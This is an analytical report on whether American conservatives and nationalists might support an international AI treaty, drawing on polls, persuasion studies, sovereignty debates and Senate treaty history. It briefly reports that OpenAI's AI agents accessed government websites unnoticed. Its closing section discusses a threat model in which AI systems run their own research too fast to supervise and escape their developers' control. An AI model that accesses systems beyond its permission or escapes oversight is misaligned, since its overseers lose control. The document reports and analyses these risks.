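The University of Maryland survey *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), from the Program for Public Consultation, comes closer to a fair debate. Its 1,202 adult respondents read briefings and the best arguments for and against several proposals, and experts from each side had reviewed the material. One proposal was an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without human control. After reading both sides, 74 percent favored it, including 75 percent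 of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats. Overall support had been 81 percent in 2024, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most people can therefore still support a binding AI treaty after reading arguments against it. But everyone read the same arguments, so the survey cannot show which of them mattered, and a ban on one kind of weapon would not slow American companies the way a cap on AI training would.

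*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. The survey also paired policies with their strongest objections, and majorities of both parties still favored mandatory safety standards. The institute wrote the objections itself, however, and an opponent might have written better ones.

### Fitting the argument to conservative values

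Some psychologists think advocates fail because they use arguments that appeal to themselves. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested arguments based on the audience's values instead, an approach often called moral reframing. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Arguments about fairness worked better on liberals, even for higher military spending. Applied to AI, this suggests telling nationalists that a treaty protects American families and traditions from unaccountable companies. Geoffrey Miller took a similar approach in a speech to national conservatives, but nobody measured whether it changed their views on a treaty.

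Results on climate policy are less encouraging, and climate policy resembles AI limits in asking people to accept costs now to avoid a global danger later. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath justified climate policy to Americans by other gains, such as economic and health benefits, instead of the usual reduction of risk. They concluded that this was unlikely to increase support. Most Americans had already chosen a side on climate change by then, but many have yet to do so on AI, so a good frame might have more effect there.

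A larger test of tailored messages found little benefit from tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run in May 2024 with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on what schools teach. An AI model argued against each participant's own position. Some people read a generic argument, and others read one the model had tailored to their personal traits and beliefs. Two more groups talked with the model, which either argued directly or asked questions that might lead them to change their own minds. Most approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. The experiments could have detected an advantage of about 2 points. They do not directly contradict Feinberg and Willer, because the messages were tailored to individual traits and not designed to match a moral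 value. They do suggest that advocates should look for one good argument before writing separate versions for every audience.

Detecting a 3-point effect takes about 4,360 people per group, or more than 17,000 Republicans for a control group and three messages. Argyle and colleagues needed fewer because they asked people for their views before and after the message, and comparing the two answers removes much of the random variation. A test of AI messages could use the same design.

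How long the effects last depends on what people hear afterward. Argyle and colleagues measured attitudes right after a single exposure, but cite earlier research that found the effects of persuasive information small and durable. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found that reading one opinion article moved people by about half a point on a 7-point scale and that the change lasted at least a month, though participants were not in the middle of a campaign. When Chong and Druckman showed people opposing messages some time apart, most gave more weight to the latest one. The Senate took five months to approve the 1987 missile treaty, and a similar delay would give opponents of an AI treaty plenty of time to get their message out last.

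Persuasion may also be weaker in everyday life than in surveys, because people are distracted and can ignore a message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports the results of a field experiment.

A senator voting on a treaty will notice calls and letters more than small changes in survey answers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI models to persuade 14,779 people and measured both their attitudes and their actions, including whether they signed real petitions or gave money to charity. The models got more people to act, but the researchers found no evidence that persuasion which changed attitudes more also changed behavior more. The argument that gains the most support for an AI treaty in a survey may therefore not be the one that gets Republican voters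 to call their senators.

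## The case from national leadership

Most Republicans want the United States to lead the world in AI, so some advocates present limits as a way to lead. They argue that the strongest country gets to write the rules, and that a president who persuades China to accept them will be remembered as a peacemaker. Other conservatives also want the country to lead, but think it should do so by building faster and signing no agreement that slows it down. Both camps can cite polls, mostly because pollsters have asked different questions.

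### Writing the rules

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration, made the case to the right in the week of Trump's Beijing visit. *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, by its AI fellow Salvador (2026), presented guardrails agreed with China as America First diplomacy and called Trump "absolutely correct to bring China to the table." Salvador conceded that China had competed illegitimately in AI, but said the United States could check compliance by technical means, "without blind trust." He also called the guardrails overwhelmingly popular among Americans, but the 77 percent he cited came from the poll that surveyed only Republican voters and asked about a deal on American terms.

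Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Grace Werner had made a similar argument a year earlier in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025). They noted that Trump had said at his inauguration that he wanted to be a peacemaker, and they urged the United States to lead in both AI technology and AI governance, as it had in space. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Americans competed hard, but they also built Intelsat, an international satellite organization, and worked with other countries to prevent collisions in orbit. Brundage and Werner also expected leadership on safety to make American AI products more attractive abroad.

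They also thought Trump was better placed than a conventional president to make such a deal. In his first term he had bargained over shared interests more than shared values, and a government that no longer puts a liberal world order first has fewer disputes with Beijing. They cited Dean Ball's view that Republicans might focus on catastrophic risks, whereas the Biden administration had combined AI with many social issues.

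Neither article proposes much restraint. Salvador wanted agreements to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to set standards for acceptable use, and he warned against "undue burdens" on American companies. Brundage and Werner wanted guardrails against catastrophic harm, with each country tracking the other's computing power to verify them. None of these measures would end an American lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent also separated limits on AI from competition in November, when he counted the pledge on human control of military AI among the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip. According to AsiaOne, he said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition."

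### The peacemaker and his prize

Some advocates appeal directly to Trump's wish for the Nobel Peace Prize. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Trump and Xi would both win it for a deal on AI, and that even an agreement on "some shared standards and testing" would be a wonderful accomplishment (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). The Lowy Institute's *Trump's Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net*, published in Australia just before the September summit, advised governments to flatter Trump, praise his dealmaking and "float the prospect of a Nobel publicly," while granting that this might be undignified. As evidence that the prize could influence him, it cited his efforts in 2025 to end the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, though it said those had not gone very well.

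In May, Salvador noted that prediction markets made Trump the favorite for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian committee gave it to Navi Pillay, a South African jurist. On November 20, the day Bessent praised the military AI pledge on television, Trump complained again about being passed over (Gooding and Stanton 2026, *Trump Pushes For Nobel Prize Again*). He supported his claim to the prize by citing the war he says he stopped between Thailand and Cambodia. He showed no sign that day of connecting the prize with AI.

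This appeal is aimed at one man, and it could hurt him with the senators whose votes he would need. Hawks who think a president wants a prize from foreigners may suspect him of accepting weaker terms to get it. Voters also have less reason to trust a hawk's support for a deal if they know he enjoys signing deals.

Voters gave Trump little credit as a peacemaker after the Beijing summit. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18, and 45 percent approved of his handling of the summit while 54 percent disapproved. That was better than his rating on foreign policy (38 percent) or as president (39 percent), so meeting Xi probably did him no harm. But 52 percent thought Xi had got more of what he wanted, and 46 percent thought Trump had. A president who wants credit for leadership has to look like he won the negotiation, which is difficult with a balanced agreement.

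### Leadership as winning the race

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, defines leadership differently. It describes the United States as being "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." Trump has said the country must have the most powerful AI systems in the world. He, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and David Sacks have argued that regulation could cause America to lose its lead.

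People who measure leadership by influence over the rules can see a cap on AI training as a gain, though those who measure it by the power of a country's AI systems will see a loss. But influence over the rules depends partly on having the best systems, since China has less reason to accept terms from a country it has overtaken. Supporters of a deal therefore also need the US to stay ahead, which may be why those who make the leadership argument to the right stop well short of proposing a cap.

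### How many Americans want to lead

In spring 2025, the research institute RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent answered 6 or higher and 37 percent answered 10. It concludes that the public shares the administration's view of AI as a contest the country must win.

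Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a lower figure. In June 2026, 43 percent of 3,488 adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too or not at all important. Most of the gap between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent comes from which answers each organization counted. About 45 percent of RAND's respondents gave a 9 or 10, close to the share who chose Pew's top two answers. Adding Pew's "somewhat" brings its total to 77 percent, close to RAND's 72.

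Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54 percent told Pew that leading was extremely or very important, and another 32 percent said it was somewhat important. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, the figures were 34 and 35 percent. The gap between age groups was wider: 56 percent of people 65 and over said leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

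Neither organization mentioned anything the country might have to give up to lead. People could rate both leadership and safety a 10.

### How many want to slow down

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told reporters that she could not accept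 the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it."

At least about 40 percent of Republicans seem to want their country to lead in AI and also want AI to develop more slowly. In the polls, 86 percent of Republicans think leading is at least somewhat important and 54 percent think AI is moving too fast. These shares add up to 140 percent, so at least 40 percent of the party must hold both views. This estimate is approximate because it treats the two polls as if they had questioned the same people.

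Trade-off questions show which of two goods people want more by making them choose. Suppose a voter rates leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9. RAND would count this voter among the 72 percent who want to lead, but a pollster who forced a choice would count them for safety. Four polls come close to forcing that choice, and they differ in what respondents must give up for caution.

For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported on a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach, to manage risks, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, described a survey of 2,702 registered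 voters by Change Research, a firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups. The fourth poll, by POLITICO, separated Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't.

| Poll | Cost of caution named in the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% for safety standards, 9% against |
| Balara, December 2025 | None, though speed keeps the country ahead of rivals | About 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
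| Swartz, April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules; more Republicans for than against |
| POLITICO, May 2026 | China develops AI faster | Non-MAGA Trump voters: 54% for safety; MAGA Trump voters: 42% for safety, 42% for speed |

Support for caution seems to weaken as questions state its drawbacks more clearly. The table can't prove that the wording caused this, because the last row covers only Trump voters, who favor speed more than other people do. The Fox News poll also found Republicans more willing than Democrats to move ahead quickly, though majorities of both wanted care. But POLITICO's question is the fairest of the four, since it also named the drawback of speed, fewer safeguards. Between 42 and 54 percent of all Trump voters chose safety when they saw both drawbacks. An advocate who tells senators that 8 in 10 voters want caution should expect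 a hawk to cite POLITICO's result in reply.

Change Research asked a similar question in March 2025, and majorities in both parties preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. In the same survey, majorities in both parties also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and an American lead, and that most choose safety when they have to choose.

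All of these questions describe the United States accepting rules, and none mentions China accepting any. An international agreement is supposed to bind both countries. A Trump voter who chose speed for fear of China might accept limits on both, as some conservative men did in Engagious's dial tests. Another might expect China to cheat and choose speed again. The 42–42 split is therefore weak evidence about support for a treaty. To measure that support, a pollster would need to offer a third answer, "slow down if China verifiably does too."

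Ball thought POLITICO's results showed that Americans want moderate outcomes and "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down." That describes most people, but 30 percent told Quinnipiac in September that American companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47 percent said companies should slow down. Quinnipiac did not mention China in its question either.

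### Whether the appeal helps or backfires

No published experiment has tested whether calling a treaty an act of leadership raises support for it. The closest is Zhang and Dafoe's, in which a message about staying ahead of China had no detectable effect on support for either military AI or cooperation. The polls give some indirect evidence, but much of it fits the argument poorly.

A president who argues that America can set the terms because it leads in AI needs people to believe that it leads. In Pew's survey, 12 percent of adults thought the United States was ahead of China in AI and 36 percent thought China was ahead. Among Republicans the figures were 17 and 30 percent, with a third unsure. People who think America is behind may agree that the leading country sets the rules and conclude that America should catch up before it negotiates. Reagan followed roughly that order with his missiles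 in Europe, though what an AI laboratory has learned can't be dismantled as missiles can.

RAND's results suggest that the appeal would work differently on people who want the opportunities AI offers and people who worry about China. Those who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, even after RAND controlled for sex, age and education, but they were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND infers that many Americans want the lead for the opportunities, while concern about China comes from a broader sense of rivalry. Inspections might satisfy people worried about China, but they would not help people waiting for a product that a cap had delayed.

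The Lowy Institute's article argues that America could accept a limit without losing ground to China. Many people in the field think Chinese developers stay close to the frontier by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, and American intelligence agencies have called this the core of China's strategy. If so, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too, and Trump could look generous without conceding anything.

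If Chinese developers rely on copying American models, an American slowdown eventually slows them too, but it first shrinks the American lead. Suppose American models improve by 10 points a month on some measure of capability and Chinese developers copy them six months later, so the American lead is 60 points. If an agreement halves the American pace, China stays six months behind, but after six months the lead is only 30 points. If American progress stops, China catches up over the same six months, and anything it discovers for itself puts it ahead. A verified cap on both countries could prevent China from pulling ahead, but the lead would still shrink, which would matter to hawks who value it for its military uses.

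The appeal to national leadership probably works best for agreements that don't affect the country's lead, such as those to keep dangerous systems from terrorists or share testing methods. Opponents of a cap on training can easily answer it by asking why the leading country would agree to stop advancing.

### The quarrel over talk of a race

Some critics think that presenting AI as a race is dangerous. Brundage and Werner argue that if Beijing comes to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it could cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or put its whole AI industry behind one national champion. They thought in 2025 that Beijing did not yet see American AI this way, but warned that if it did, it could probably build a giant data center much faster than the United States.

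They don't think the race has a finish line, either. China has plenty of skilled engineers and mainly lacks computing power, which Washington cannot withhold forever. Each tenfold increase in computing power also brings much less than a tenfold improvement in a model, so they expect both countries to have very powerful AI. They think export controls have slowed China's progress but "are only postponing the inevitable."

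People who favor the race can accept nearly all of this and still disagree, because they see delaying China as the point of it. Bessent, for example, wants better models now because people are already using Chinese ones in cyberattacks. A delay of a year or two is worth a great deal if the next few years matter far more than the ones after. It is worth much less, and rules that bind both countries are worth more, if both will end up with the same dangerous systems anyway. Polls can't settle which of these is true, and neither side has shown how long the American lead would last.

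Recent events don't clearly support the critics' fear that competition crowds out cooperation. New chip restrictions did not stop Trump and Xi from reaching their understanding on military AI in November. But that understanding does not slow either country down. To go further, Brundage and Werner advised reassuring Beijing that America does not mean to undermine its authority. A president who has promised voters that he will force China to accept American rules would find that hard to say.

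## The case from sovereignty

Sovereignty is a country's right to make its own decisions, and both sides of the argument over AI limits appeal to it. Opponents fear that foreign officials would decide what American companies may build, while supporters fear that machines, or the few companies that own them, will decide matters that belong to voters and the people they elect.

### The fear of drift

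Michael Kratsios has made the opponents' case most often. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected international control of AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that he wanted a system rooted in national independence and sovereignty. The next day, the UN launched an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance anyway, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

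He explained his reasons in New Delhi five months later, in a speech published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Governance has to fit the needs of particular people, he said, so it "must be local." He argued that officials use safety as an excuse to centralize power, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control." He also told governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination." That would rule out almost any agreement, since an agreement has to bind countries to be more than symbolic, and binding them takes away some of their freedom to decide.

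Kratsios offered other countries "real AI sovereignty" instead, which meant owning and using the best technology available, most of it American. In June a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, called a similar idea "innovation sovereignty," according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). An Indian nationalist might not be reassured. Kratsios recalled in his speech that the Biden administration had put India in a second tier for AI exports, and a future president could do so again.

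The administration took its objection to the G20 in September 2026. Before ministers met in North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would ask members to create no new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that this request was about procedure, since Washington opposed any body that could write rules but proposed no rules of its own. At the meeting the Americans also urged members to avoid new rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Canada had signaled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and safety. The ministers agreed on a statement, and none of its six headings, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), mentions safety or human control.

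After Xi Jinping's visit later that month, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control," as reported in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). He could therefore accept a hotline with Beijing while opposing its expansion into global governance.

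Some conservatives distrust even the warnings about AI. *The New American*, a magazine linked to the John Birch Society, asked in a headline whether the warnings were a "New Globalist Push" (Kyrylenko 2026, *The “Rogue AI” Scare*). The society has long wanted the United States to leave the United Nations.

### Losing control to machines and companies

The opposite argument starts from the idea that a people governs itself only if its elected representatives can make important decisions and reverse them. Representatives lose that power if developers cannot stop a system they have built, or if a company sets its own rules for one. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals."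 Few American nationalists will accept this argument from Guterres, but some of their own politicians say something similar.

Senator Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, and that AI threatens both (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025). In another speech, he called decisions about AI "questions about the nature of this republic given to us by God" (*Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*). In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, he also refused to let "the tech oligarchs reign supreme," but the remedies he proposed there are American laws, such as requiring companies to supply their own electricity for data centers. His argument supports regulation at home and doesn't require a treaty.

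A further reason for a nationalist to want an international agreement is that American law does not reach Chinese laboratories, whose mistakes could still harm Americans. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* makes this point against Kratsios, who had not explained how guarding sovereignty would protect the country from a pandemic started abroad with AI's help. An advocate could therefore present a treaty as a way for Americans to get a say over foreign laboratories. In return, foreigners would get a say over American ones, and how much of a say would depend on the treaty's design.

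Recent events lend some support to the argument about companies. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission earlier that year without the company noticing at the time. Days later, at the White House, the heads of the largest AI companies signed the voluntary accord that Trump announced in place of cooperation with China. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that this "morally binding" document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties. That is a weakness for anyone who wants elected officials in charge.

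In mid-September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT," and he called AI risk a "HOAX." *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) discusses these posts alongside a rally the next day where Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both spoke. Trump's position is also a claim about sovereignty, because it puts control of AI in the hands of someone voters chose. But it gives them no control after he leaves office, or over laboratories in other countries.

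### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has built a diplomatic proposal on similar ground. On November 30, 2026, he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" and that humans must always keep control of it. He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

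- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail resembles the pledge on human control of military AI that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen, but covers far more than weapons. The announcement mentions no new world body. It offers other countries the expertise of Britain's own AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that tests advanced models, and says the institute will publish proposed international standards before the leaders meet in Miami. That ought to make the compact easier for nationalists to accept, though the third guardrail does not specify who would choose the independent experts, which would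 probably matter a great deal to an American senator.

The compact's prospects are poor. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block the compact, and in September Washington asked the G20 not to create anything that would govern AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says that Burnham must also deal with China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements at home and a very tight schedule. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated British law, so he will be asking others to accept principles that Britain has not yet written into such a law.

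### Treaties the Senate refused

American nationalists have defeated treaties before, most famously the Treaty of Versailles. Article 10 of the League of Nations charter, which was part of the treaty, committed members to protect one another's territory against attack. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed reservations, including one that said the United States accepted no such duty unless Congress agreed in each case. President Woodrow Wilson told Democrats to reject the treaty in that form. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the treaty with reservations, seven votes short of two-thirds. About a dozen and a half senators opposed the League on any terms, but more than enough of the others to approve the treaty would have accepted Lodge's conditions. Wilson's refusal to compromise therefore did as much to defeat it as the nationalists'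 objections.

In the early 1950s John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, feared that UN human rights treaties would override American law. He proposed a constitutional amendment under which treaties would take effect inside the country only through legislation. President Dwight Eisenhower, also a Republican, fought the amendment because it would have restricted his conduct of foreign policy. In February 1954 a milder version, which would have required an act of Congress for executive agreements to become domestic law, won 60 votes to 31 in the Senate, one short of the required two-thirds. To weaken support for the amendment, the administration had already promised not to ask the Senate to approve the UN's human rights covenants.

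On December 4, 2012, the Senate rejected the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The vote was 61 to 38 in favor, five short of the two-thirds required. The treaty drew largely on American law. Bob Dole, the former Republican leader and a disabled veteran, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support it, and eight Republicans voted yes. Opponents argued that a committee of experts in Geneva might interfere with parents who taught disabled children at home. The committee can only make recommendations, and under the resolution before the Senate, the treaty would not have changed American law by itself.

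The fear of drift has some basis, however. In 2014 the same committee declared that members must abolish guardianship systems in which someone else makes decisions for a disabled adult, and several governments denied having agreed to this.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Who oversees or interprets it | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1920 | 49–35, failed | A council and assembly of member countries | Two years |
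| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 88–2 | A commission of the two countries | Six months |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93–5 | A commission of the two countries | Six months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | An international agency with its own inspectors | 90 days |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 61–38, failed | A committee of independent experts | One year |

Unlike the two treaties that failed, each nuclear treaty had only one other party, so no majority of foreign governments could outvote the United States. The nuclear treaties limited a few kinds of weapons that the government already owned, whereas the League's charter might have sent Americans to war and the disability convention dealt with schools and families. The nuclear treaties also required the two governments to settle disputes between themselves. Exit rights don't explain why the other two failed, because members could leave all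 five.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost everything nationalists dislike in a treaty, yet Bill Clinton got it through a Republican Senate. Nearly every country has joined it, and inspectors from its agency in The Hague visit private chemical plants. When the Senate approved it, the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, and the chemical industry's main trade association supported the treaty. The Senate also attached 28 conditions, one of which barred inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories. The law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security.

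A cap on AI training would resemble this treaty more than a missile treaty, because it would regulate private companies. It would lack the first advantage, since Washington is not giving up advanced AI, and the industry's support is uncertain. Nicastro reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slowdown backed by government regulation, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies supported the idea. They might not support a particular treaty that put inspectors in their own buildings.

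### What kind of nationalism gets in the way

The word "nationalism" covers both attachment to one's country and belief in its superiority, which psychologists measure separately. In *Toward a Measure of Patriotic and Nationalistic Attitudes* (1989), Rick Kosterman and Seymour Feshbach gave a questionnaire to 239 people, most of them students, and found that the two feelings were distinct. A person can therefore love the United States without thinking that it should dominate others. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but later researchers have kept the distinction.

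Belief in national superiority seems to be the bigger obstacle to an agreement on equal terms. In a survey experiment for *The Impact of In-Group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim varied which countries gained or lost from a trade policy. Americans generally put other Americans' welfare first, especially if they thought Americans more deserving. Some who saw countries as competitors preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both. A cap on AI that binds China equally would not satisfy them, although it might satisfy people who are attached to their country and just don't want anyone else to run it.

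In *Nationalisms in International Politics* (2022), Kathleen Powers argues that people who think of their nation as a community of equals are more inclined to cooperate with other countries than people who think of it as a single united body. Powers did not study AI, but an advocate could apply her argument by presenting a treaty as a fair bargain in which each country keeps its word, rather than as a step toward global unity.

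*At What Cost?* (2023), by Ryan Brutger and Richard Clark, examines how support for international organizations also depends on what a country pays and how much power it gets in return. Opponents of a new AI agency could attack its budget and the United States' share of the votes. American allies would probably expect an equal vote, while American nationalists would want a veto.

The public may nevertheless dislike world bodies less than the Senate's record suggests. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports a survey about hypothetical climate agreements in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support was higher for agreements that included more countries and imposed a small penalty on those that missed their targets, and Americans responded to these features much as Europeans did. But the penalty fell on countries,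 whereas the tribunal that Guisinger and Saunders asked about would have had power over American citizens and companies. Few Republicans wanted that tribunal, even when experts from their own party did.

### Designs that protect independence, and what they cost

A treaty between only the United States and China would avoid anything resembling a world government, but it would leave other countries free to do what the two had banned. Developers could move their largest training projects to a country outside the treaty. Washington and Beijing could close part of this gap by applying the cap to their own companies everywhere and by refusing to sell chips to anyone who exceeds it. Kratsios says that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI services live abroad, so American rules could affect a great many people in other countries. Those countries' governments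 would have had no part in writing the rules, and their nationalists would have good reason to complain.

The two governments would give up less sovereignty without a new agency. They could set up a joint commission, as they did for missiles, and leave enforcement to each country's own regulators. Congress would pass the American rules, which would answer Bricker's complaint, but the cap would not bind companies until the law passed, and a later Congress could repeal it. The commission would also need both sides to agree before it could update a technical limit. If developers learned to get the same ability from half the computing power, an unrevised cap would become half as strict.

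Exit clauses are popular with nationalists and carry little risk in a missile treaty, because missiles take years to build and six months' notice is a small part of the time a rival has to respond. With AI, the notice could be most of that time. If training a new system takes four months and a government prepares its chips and data during the notice period, six months' notice gives the other side ten months before the system exists, and three months' notice, as in New START, gives it seven. A longer notice period would be safer, but nationalists would see it as a repeat of the League of Nations' two-year notice requirement. A fixed term, like the five years of SALT I, would give Congress a regular chance to reconsider, but the limits could lapse in a year when relations were bad, as New START's did in 2026.

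The hardest choice is how to monitor compliance. Nationalists don't object to satellites, which were enough to verify the 1972 US-Soviet arms agreements, but satellites can at best show that a data center exists and roughly how much power it uses. That might be enough to enforce a limit on new data centers, but a cap on what companies train inside them would require either inspectors or devices that record how chips are used.

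Objections to inspections would depend on who employs the inspectors. Chinese government inspectors would answer to no world body, and the Senate accepted Soviet inspectors in Utah in 1988, but hawks would suspect them of spying on the country's most valuable technology. Staff of an international agency might worry hawks somewhat less and nationalists more. The U.S. conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention offer a compromise, since they keep evidence in the country and let the president refuse an inspection. China would certainly ask for the same right to refuse, and whenever one side used it, the other could not tell whether it was protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a violation.

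Trump himself has endorsed one form of international verification. In September 2025, while Kratsios was rejecting global governance, Trump promised an AI verification system to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, according to a news item carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The treaty bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors, and George W. Bush's administration rejected a plan to add them in 2001. An automated system would avoid the foreign officials nationalists object to. But each government would still have to trust whoever built it, and an American president would have trouble persuading senators to trust a Chinese-built system.

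## The case from deterrence, and the objection that China will cheat

Hawks who support limits on AI seldom claim to trust China. They argue that a system that escapes control endangers its owner, that each country can threaten to wreck the other's riskiest projects, that Washington controls chips Beijing wants, and that both governments fear terrorists. Other hawks answer that China would sign an agreement, break it and pull ahead. Treasury Secretary Bessent made a version of this objection on September 8, 2026, in remarks reported by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

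### A danger to its owner

Unlike most weapons, an AI system that escaped its developers' control would threaten everyone, including the country that built it, so a hawk has a selfish reason to fear American recklessness as well as Chinese. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats this as a matter of national security. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

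They worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. A company could make 10,000 copies of an AI that matches a world-class AI researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, perhaps too fast for people to supervise. They think anyone who tried this at full speed with existing safeguards would probably lose control.

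Competition makes officials more willing to take the risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in an AI race would accept a chance of disaster above 10 percent, because falling behind a rival would seem worse. The AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy, in *The AI Deal of the Century?* (RealClearWire, 2025), recalls Senator Ted Cruz joking that he would rather die and become American paperclips than Chinese ones. The joke refers to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

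A hawk can oppose a limit without sharing Cruz's preference. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unlimited race carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI and a 20 percent chance that China comes to dominate the United States. An agreement cuts the risk of losing control to 2 percent but raises the risk of Chinese domination to 25 percent, because China might cheat. The agreement is then better for anyone who thinks losing control is at least about two-thirds as bad as Chinese domination. If cheating would raise the risk of domination to 40 percent, the agreement is better only for people who think losing control is at least two and a half times as bad. So a hawk could accept everything Hendrycks and colleagues say about losing control and still reject a limit he expected China to break.

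### The threat of sabotage

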